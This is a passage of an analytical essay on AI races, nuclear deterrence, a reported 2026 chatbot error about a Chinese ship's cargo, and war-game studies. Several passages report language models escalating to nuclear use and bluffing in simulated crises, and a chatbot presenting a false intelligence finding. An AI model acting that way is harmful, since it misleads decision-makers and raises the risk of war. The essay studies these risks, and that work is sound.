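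She also thinks AGI could help keep the peace. Leaders could use it to run simulations that estimate what sanctions would do to their own economy, how a blockade would affect politics in the other country, or whether a clash between allies might spread. Governments and companies would build their own simulations but agree on common ways to test them. If rivals received similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

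Her argument assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power developers use. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Her Cold War example is better evidence for openness than for speed, because satellites would have ended the missile gap scare whether missile development was fast or slow.

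Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives within a few years, as many AI developers expect, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so hurrying would shorten it only a little. Better information also does not always calm a government. It could confirm that a rival is about to win, or show that an attack would succeed now but not in a year.

### The "suicide region"

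MAIM and the Manhattan Trap both assume that governments can be frightened into restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of an AI disaster would not restrain them, however bad the disaster. In his model, first circulated in December 2025, two countries can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins. V is the value of AGI to the winner, I is the cost of deploying it, and p is the chance that it works safely. If it does not, both countries suffer damage D. In the simplest version, the loser gets nothing even if the AGI is safe.

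A country that deploys first expects pV − (1 − p)D − I. It wins the prize with probability p, suffers the disaster with probability 1 − p, and pays the cost in either case. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it expects −(1 − p)D. It cannot win anything, but the disaster would hurt it just as much. Deploying is therefore better when:

pV − (1 − p)D − I > −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels and leaves pV > I. The country deploys if the prize is worth more than V* = I/p. With I = 1 and p = 0.1, V* is 10, whether D is 100 or 1,000.

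Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where p is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. Here waiting is worth 0, because a country that does not attack can expect peace to continue. An attack makes sense only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is more than 0, so V must exceed V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p. The prospect of a worse war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. With the same I and p, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises V* from 910 to 9,010.

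By the same formula, with D at 100, a country with no rival would deploy AGI only for a prize above 910, but a country in a race would deploy for any prize above 10. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 500, deploying first has an expected value of −41, compared with −90 for letting the rival deploy. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, yet each prefers to go first. A larger D widens this range without making either country more cautious.

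The result is worse if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country gives itself a 10% chance of deploying AGI safely and its rival 5%. With D at 100, V* falls to −40, so the country would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from going first. The more people feared a disaster, the more reason they would then have to race.

### If waiting lowers the risk

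Tan's result depends on the assumption that a country cannot make its rival's AGI safer by waiting. In his model, AGI becomes safer as researchers have more time to work on it, but he compares deploying first with deploying second at a single moment, when both countries face the same risk.

Suppose instead that when one country waits, its rival feels less pressure and spends another year on safety. If the rival's chance of success is then q, waiting is worth −(1 − q)D, and the disaster terms no longer cancel. The threshold becomes V* = (I + (q − p)D)/p, which rises with D whenever q is greater than p.

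If each year of research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth, a system with a 10% chance of being safe this year has a 19% chance next year. The table shows how this affects V*.

| What happens if the country waits | V* when D is 100 | V* when D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear case: peace continues | 910 | 9,010 |
| AGI race: rival deploys at once | 10 | 10 |
| AGI race: rival deploys a year later | 100 | 910 |

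The result therefore fails if waiting lowers the risk even slightly. The last row would be the same if there were a one-in-ten chance that the rival would never deploy, and it otherwise still deployed at once. The nuclear formula is the extreme case, q = 1, in which waiting removes the risk completely.

A serious AI accident might slow the race by persuading leaders that D is higher than they thought, although Tan doubts that such a "warning shot" would work unless it led governments to change the rewards and penalties. Suppose an accident raised leaders' estimate of D from 100 to 1,000. If waiting gave the rival another year, a country that valued AGI at 500 would have deployed before the accident but would wait after it.

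Tan's conclusion still holds in the situation he describes, when both countries are ready and neither believes that the other will delay. In a 2025 RAND model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that both countries could hold back if the expected harm from losing control outweighed the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. That suggests an agreement would be much easier to reach early.

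Inspections might help for a while. If each country could see that its rival was years from AGI, it could take more time on safety. But Tan expects a sprint at the end, because a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. The openness Kreps recommends could therefore make the last months of a race more dangerous.

### Changing the rewards of the race

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the idea of the suicide region to dismiss deterrence as a "comforting delusion". That goes too far, because the countries in Tan's model can only deploy or wait and cannot sabotage each other. Suppose that sabotage stops nine out of ten attempts to deploy, has no downside for the attacker and does not lead to war. The disaster still cancels out, but the chance of winning the prize falls by 90%, and V* rises from 10 to 100. If each successful attack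 also did damage worth 10 to the country that raced, V* would be 1,000. Sabotage can therefore discourage racing in this model, but only if it is much more reliable than it seems likely to be in practice.

Tan proposes a penalty that works similarly. A developer would deposit money before deploying AGI and lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make the developer as cautious as someone who cared about both countries. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D were the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

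He also proposes that the winner share its gains, which would make losing the race less frightening. With I = 1, p = 0.1 and D = 100, the loser would have to receive 49.7% of the prize before both countries became as cautious as would be best for them jointly. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China some of the benefits of an American superintelligence would have to include a very large share to meet that standard. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promise once it had the power to break it.

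## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner expects the winner of the AI race to be able to dictate terms to China, but China could refuse as long as it could still destroy American cities. To dominate a nuclear power, the winner would have to take away that country's second-strike capability. If AI makes that possible, winning the race is worth much more, and a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a motive to use them first. If AI does not, the loser of the race would be weaker but could still deter an invasion.

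*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck its rivals' infrastructure with cyberattacks or overwhelm their armies with drones, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear retaliation. The paper suggests that AI might create such a monopoly by locating submarines or mobile missile launchers, or by shooting down any missiles that survived an attack.

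### Finding submarines

Navies search for submarines mainly by sound, because seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Modern submarines are very quiet, and the sea is full of other sounds. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater. An attacker would also have to find all of them at about the same time. By his account, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if even one survived.

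AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Besides sonar, these might include magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull and satellite radar that picks up slight wakes on the surface. But Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that no algorithm can fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier sea. A detector sensitive enough to register very faint signals also produces more false alarms.

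Suppose ten submarines patrol 50 million square kilometres of ocean, which the searcher divides into 500,000 squares, each ten kilometres across. If the detector wrongly reports a submarine in one in every thousand empty squares, each sweep produces about 500 false alarms. AI that cut the error rate by 90% would still leave about 50, or five for every real submarine.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to analyse passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved submarine detection. He calls these advances "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

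In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more worried. He describes large fleets of radar satellites, and satellites that use pulses of light to detect submarines up to 200 metres down. The light pulses need clear weather, and the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine after the satellites found it. Pimpale thinks the cost of such a system has protected submarines so far, and that AI could reduce that cost.

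Defenders can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine from underwater loudspeakers. They also benefit from the same technology as the searcher. Stefanick points out that a navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. This matters most for Russia and China, whose submarines are easier to detect than American ones and usually stay near home, where aircraft, mines and other submarines protect them. Graham and Singer write in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. The network may threaten American submarines there but could also help protect China's own.

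From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. AI could give one side a similar advantage for a few years, even if submarines never become easy to detect throughout the oceans.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. A crew can hide its truck in a tunnel or under netting, then move it at night or under cloud, so a satellite photograph soon goes out of date. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres during an incoming missile's half-hour flight, so the attacker would have to cover a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the flight took ten minutes, the circle would be a ninth as large. Roads and terrain would make both areas smaller.

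AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and it could train software to recognise the launchers that China displays in parades. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. An attacker would not need a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard a small area with nuclear weapons.

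Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares tracking mobile missiles to the way American car insurers track customers through a phone app. An insurer can tell from speed, location and habits whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An army could look for similar patterns in the movements of missile trucks. But customers agree to install the app, while missile crews try to give away as little as possible.

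Many of the countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. The defender can cover roads with netting, drive faster or build decoys. If 100 launchers travel with 400 convincing decoys, the attacker has to destroy 500 vehicles. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, although that might start a war. Overall, mobile launchers seem more vulnerable to AI than submarines. This matters more to Russia and China than to the United States, which has no mobile launchers.

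### Missile defence and the Golden Dome

An attacker with a good missile defence would not need to destroy every enemy weapon before launch, because it could shoot down the few it missed. But a missile from Russia or China reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, at roughly 20 times the speed of sound, and it can release decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light decoy, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI may become better at telling decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and an enemy can hide that data or stage misleading tests.

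In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called the Golden Dome. He estimated its cost at $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office had no detailed design, so it costed its own system that would broadly meet Trump's order. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Russia or China could still overwhelm it, and some of their missiles would hit their targets, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

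Most of the money would pay for interceptors in orbit. They would attack a missile in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough at any moment. The CBO's system would need 7,800 of them to engage ten missiles, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The CBO estimates that this layer would account for about 70% of the acquisition cost of just over $1 trillion, or roughly $70 billion for each of the ten missiles. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has told Congress that the interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable. Without them, the CBO's total would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports.

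Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this economic disadvantage. In his example, an enemy missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Building more interceptors would make sense if AI cut their price to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. But he forecasts only a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal. On the CBO's figures, a tenfold reduction would still leave the defender spending about $7 billion per enemy missile, far more than the missile itself costs.

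Missile defence is more dangerous when combined with a first strike. A system that Russia's whole arsenal could easily overwhelm might still stop the few missiles that survived an attack.

An attacker might also try to keep launch orders from getting through. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on nuclear command and control the hardest part to assess, but thinks they might only delay retaliation while the attacker attacked the weapons. Nuclear powers have backup networks and command bunkers up to 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

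### How reliable a first strike would have to be

Suppose an attacker faces 600 warheads, roughly as many as China has, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, six survive. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is about 0.2% (0.99^600). A missile defence with a 90% chance of stopping each missile has about a 53% chance of stopping all six. An attacker with both capabilities would therefore face nearly even odds of at least one nuclear explosion on its own territory.

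To have a 99% chance of leaving no warheads without any missile defence, the attacker could afford to miss only about one in 60,000.

Independence is a poor assumption, however, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and the whole attack may rely on the same satellites and software. In each row of the table, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any given warhead, so six survive on average.

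| How the attack fails | Chance that no warhead survives | Warheads left if any survive |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each warhead | 0.2% | Usually a handful |
| Separately for each of 50 groups of 12 warheads | 60% | At least 12 |
| All at once, through a single shared fault | 99% | All 600 |

For a given reliability, assuming that failures are independent makes a disarming strike look harder than it is. But it also makes a failed strike look less severe, because it implies almost no chance that 20 or more warheads survive. The same applies to missile defence. If one type of decoy fools either every interceptor or none, the chance of stopping all six missiles rises from 53% under independence to 90%, but in the other 10% of cases all six get through.

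China's weapons may be closer to the second row than the first, because China seems to store most of its warheads together, away from their launchers, in peacetime. Dispersing the warheads would make a disarming strike harder, but American analysts who saw this in satellite images might take it for preparation for war.

### Whether countermeasures would hold against superintelligence

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could keep its deterrent even against superintelligence. An attacker would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned, and could never rehearse the attack against the real target. AGI might produce better simulations, but leaders would have no good way of checking them, so no government could measure the 99% in the example above.

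Fearon also thinks some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose a route, even a superintelligence cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the information. Missile crews could choose their hiding places in a similar way.

The defender would not need AGI of its own. It could disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy navies could not follow. If its rival's missile defence became almost perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the rival's country in advance. Fearon admits that such measures would be dangerous and expensive. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

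Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so the defender might face several new weapons at once, including some nobody has yet imagined. They compare the possible gap to the one between the Spanish conquistadors and the Aztecs. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no sensible policy to discuss. He adds that racing would not make sense either, because no government could safely trust even its own leaders with such power.

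The disagreement is largely about whether the defender would have time to respond. Fearon expects delays in production and training to provide that time. This is convincing if AI takes a decade to transform the armed forces, but less so if an intelligence explosion and automated factories shorten that to months. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, thinks deterrence will probably survive but told 80,000 Hours that very fast AI progress could change her assessment.

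Pimpale describes a scenario that does not depend on unimaginable weapons. If AI lets one country build satellites and interceptors far more cheaply, its rival may keep inventing countermeasures but be unable to afford enough of them. He adds that accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken a moral barrier to attacking.

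Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in costs relies partly on the accounts of two rocket companies. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70–80%. This is possible, since Pimpale expects AI to make components cheaper and remove much of the paperwork in defence contracts. But it is a much stronger assumption than that AI will automate the engineers' work.

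*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. This middle position seems the most plausible unless AI progress is extremely fast, because the defender only has to leave the attacker unsure of success, not guarantee that its own weapons would survive.

### What nuclear deterrence would still prevent

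Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. If deterrence survives AGI, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because governments will take extreme risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Countries would still have a reason to race in that case, since each would rather have a monopoly on AGI than face a rival that has one, but the race would be far more dangerous.

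They give several examples of such risks. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. A government that feared assassination by AI-guided drones could give more people that power. It could also build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop it. A weaker state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, hoping that the prospect of a nuclear winter would deter an attacker. Missile defence would be useless against that threat. Each of these steps would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion more likely.

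Even a secure arsenal does not deter every attack. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI could win many such wars, so war might become more common without nuclear war becoming much more likely. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

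Fearon is less reassuring about wars over places that both sides value highly. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A country whose army is losing can still raise its bid. He names Taiwan as one place where this could happen. Conventional weapons improved by AI might therefore help the winner of the race in minor conflicts but lead to nuclear threats sooner in a major one.

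### Fear of disarmament and the time to decide

Governments may respond to the threat of being disarmed long before anyone can disarm them. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the warheads land. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

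*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes the work of James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy. He argues that AI could undermine deterrence by shortening decision times and introducing machine reasoning that is hard to understand, both of which could interfere with the careful signals that rivals use to avoid war. This danger could exist even if AI could not find submarines.

Rendall and colleagues warn that governments short of time might let AI decide whether to launch. Research by Schwartz and Horowitz, also described in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests another reason to do so: nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them.

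The Pentagon estimates that a warning takes four minutes to reach a Chinese command centre. On that estimate, leaders would have about 26 minutes to respond to a missile that arrives after 30. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Leaders who feared losing their weapons would then have six minutes to decide whether to fire and to complete the launch.

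## A false report about a Chinese ship and simulated nuclear crises

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war long before it can find submarines or shoot down missiles. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared an armed boarding of a Chinese ship because a chatbot had made a mistake about its cargo. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could already help cause a nuclear war by worsening the judgement of the people in charge.

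### The report about the ship

CNN revealed the incident on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relied on people familiar with the incident, four of whom described how far the preparations had gone.

According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and produced the false finding that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

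Commanders treated it like any other report. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot and was wrong, so they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

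The formatting may have mattered as much as the original mistake. The analyst could have doubted the answer, knowing it came from a chatbot, but a commander who saw only the finished report had no obvious reason to doubt it.

The story depends entirely on CNN's unnamed sources. Many other outlets repeated it without finding witnesses of their own, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command commented. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial products.

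TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. It is also unclear why officials finally looked at the intelligence again. They may always do so before boarding a foreign ship, in which case their procedures worked, though very late, or they may have been lucky that one officer was suspicious. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and officials said that the armed forces have no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information before acting on it, which suggests that the same thing could happen again.

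Rivalry with China probably contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon wants AI to speed up decisions partly because it fears falling behind China, and more than 1.3 million of its staff used the chatbot service GenAI.mil within five months. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under more pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Spreading existing chatbots through a military does little to bring superintelligence closer, but it can still make war more likely.

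### How far it was from a nuclear war

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) presents the incident as one that could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive calls it "merely a misuse of resources", because the officials caught the mistake in time.

Even if the boarding had gone ahead, several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon. People would probably have had to die on the ship, and China would have had to respond with force rather than a protest. The fighting would then have had to spread, and one of the two governments would have had to decide that using a nuclear weapon was better than losing or accepting a ceasefire.

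Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boarding had a 20% chance of killing someone, that China would then respond with force 20% of the time, that this response would lead to war 20% of the time, and that such a war had a 10% chance of becoming nuclear. The boarding would have carried a risk of nuclear war of about 1 in 1,250. That is small, but fifty such boardings would carry a combined risk of almost 4%.

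Two older mistakes suggest that the early steps are not very likely. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none on board. In 1999 the CIA picked the wrong building as a target, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the Chinese government did not respond with force.

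Intelligence officers made almost exactly this mistake without AI in the *Yinhe* case. AI changes how often such reports appear and how quickly they reach someone who can act on them. China's armed forces are also much stronger than in the 1990s, so its government has more ways to respond.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Some Cold War false alarms began much closer to a nuclear launch. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers recognised the alarm as false within minutes, after contacting the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

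On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles.

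| | 1979 | 1983 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the error | Exercise data in a live system | Sunlight on clouds | A chatbot's false conclusion |
| Apparent threat | Massive missile attack | Five missiles | Nuclear components on a ship |
| Likely response if believed | Nuclear retaliation | Nuclear retaliation | Armed boarding |
| Time before the decision | Minutes | Minutes | Probably hours or more |
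| How people found the error | Checked other sensors | Judgement, then radar | Examined the report's origin |

*AI In The Line Of Fire* cites both alarms as evidence that human judgement is irreplaceable. Petrov's case is the stronger evidence, because he had no time to investigate and used his general knowledge of how a war would start. The officers in 1979 relied more on comparing separate sensors, which a computer could also have done. But Petrov could not have ordered a launch, and his superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false when radar showed no missiles.

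The officers in 1979 and 1983 could check the warning against equipment that did not have the same fault. This is harder when a chatbot has already merged several sources into one conclusion, because two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from the same mistake. Nuclear warning systems that use AI would need at least one source of information that the AI cannot access.

### Language models as national leaders

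Researchers have also tested what language models recommend when they play national leaders in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for two simulated weeks. After each day's moves, another model simulated the consequences and described them to all eight.

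The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now long out of date. All five escalated to some extent, often by building up their armed forces, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear attack. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards answers they prefer. This suggests that a developer's training choices affect how warlike a model's advice is.

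Korean critics have questioned the simulation's design. OhmyNews' *'AI가 주저없이 핵단추 눌렀다'는 보도보다 더 놀라운 것* objects that Rivera and colleagues ran the game only a few times and that even private messages between two countries were revealed to everyone. Invasion and nuclear attack were also listed alongside diplomacy as options, with little to show how much more serious they are.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. In every game, the players led two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

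In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement of what it would do and a secret action. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words and did not number them, so that the models had to work out which were more severe.

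He also simulated accidents by having the game occasionally replace a model's chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that model was told that the change was an accident, much as a government might know that a missile launch was unauthorised while its rival could see only the missile.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Three games (14%) ended in full strategic nuclear war. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. OhmyNews points out that many news reports wrongly turned the 95% into a claim that AI chooses nuclear war 95% of the time, when most games stopped short of full nuclear war.

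Deadlines had a large effect. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. An official who tested such a model in a calm scenario could therefore misjudge what it would advise in a crisis.

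### Comparing models with people

People who play war games know that nobody will die, so they may also take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. A high rate of nuclear use in a game is therefore weak evidence about AI unless people have played the same game.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the decisions of national security experts and OpenAI's models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the models simulated similar teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive. Their answers changed considerably with the instructions, but describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the researchers had a model write out the team's discussion, the players agreed with one another far too easily.

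That last weakness is worrying for anyone who wants to replace human advisers with AI. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers argued for days, and some early proposals for air strikes lost support. A model that simulates a group of advisers but produces little disagreement would give a leader false reassurance.

The results do not measure how often AI advice would lead to nuclear use, because Payne started every game with two nuclear powers in a serious crisis and every game had to produce a winner. The results are also imprecise. Even for the same models and scenarios, three strategic wars in 21 games would be consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 36%, if the games were independent.

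It may also be quite easy to make models more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used the design of an earlier war game and found that two simple changes, which required no retraining, greatly reduced escalation. This is encouraging, but it also confirms that a model's advice depends on how it is set up. A user who wanted more aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily.

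AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) raises the more basic objection that governments will not give AI the role it has in these games. Leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. There are no data from real nuclear wars to train a model on, and an enemy might feed it false inputs. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces need AI less for nuclear targeting than for finding moving drones and launchers. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese army, none concerned nuclear decisions.

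This is a good argument against the idea that a chatbot will soon order a launch, but it is less convincing about advice. Futurism quotes an expert who has heard senior American commanders ask for a system that could draw on war game results in a crisis. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that people may also follow AI without deciding to, because its answer looks like an ordinary intelligence report by the time it reaches them. The games are therefore most useful as a warning about what such advice might contain, but we can't use them to predict how much notice a president would take of it.

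### How AI could worsen human judgement

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on technology and security policy, argue that AI adds to problems human decision-makers already have. They say it can amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up a spiral of escalation, and flood leaders with more information than they can handle in a crisis.

Psychic numbing is one such blind spot, and Slovic and Lin (2020) had already applied psychological research of this kind to nuclear decisions. People care a great deal about one victim, but their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In one experiment Slovic helped run, donors gave about twice as much to help a single named child as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A computer that showed a president several nuclear options with an estimated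 death toll for each might have a similar effect, making the choice between two million and three million deaths look like a technical matter.

More information can also hurt. A president with half an hour to respond to an attack cannot read hundreds of pages, so software would have to choose what to show. If it left out reasons to doubt a warning, the president might not know they existed. AI Frontiers adds that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas proposed. The frightening options from the first days of the Cuban crisis would have been harder to reject if leaders had had only an hour to decide.

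The information may also be deliberately false. In a Foreign Affairs article summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher worries about deepfakes, which are convincing but false videos, images or recordings. A deepfake in 2022 appeared to show the Ukrainian president telling his people to lay down their arms. She fears that another could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to attack. President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes on social media, and since he alone can order an American nuclear launch, even a few minutes of confusion could be disastrous.

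These arguments are plausible, and there is good evidence for the human weaknesses they rely on. There is much less evidence that AI makes those weaknesses worse in a real nuclear crisis, because no government is known to have used it in one. The ship incident supports the general idea, but it involved an analyst's error rather than a leader's panic.

### Whether AI could improve warning

AI could also prevent mistakes. During the same war with Iran, an American missile hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the armed forces had missed an analyst's note identifying the building and that their computer systems did not share information. Software that searched every database before a strike might have found the note. But the military had already used AI on a large scale to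 choose targets in that war, so using AI does not by itself prevent such mistakes.

Lin (2025) himself argues that AI could help with planning, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. He also wants governments to use AI to strengthen human oversight, which presumably includes pointing out mistakes that a tired officer has missed.

Better warning could be especially valuable. Suppose a surprise nuclear attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and a warning system always detects one but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. There would be about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so an alarm would have roughly a 1% chance of being real. If AI removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, that chance would rise to about 9%.

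Even then, ten out of eleven alarms would be false, and people might trust the better system too much. If leaders retaliated after one false alarm in 100, the original system would cause an accidental war about once in 1,000 years. The improved system would cause one about once in 10,000 years if leaders stayed equally sceptical. But if its good record led them to retaliate after one false alarm in five, it would cause a war about once in 500 years, twice as often as the original.

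So the benefit of AI in warning depends on whether people's trust in it grows faster than its accuracy. People would also have trouble judging its accuracy, because there have been no real attacks to test it on and few false alarms. Using AI to find reasons to doubt an alarm seems safer than using it to confirm one, because a country with secure submarines could still retaliate later if the AI wrongly rejected a real warning.

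### What pledges of human control cover

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, the first such statement by American and Chinese leaders. A senior Trump administration official told Politico in 2025 that the administration also supports human control. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a policy of keeping people involved in nuclear decisions.

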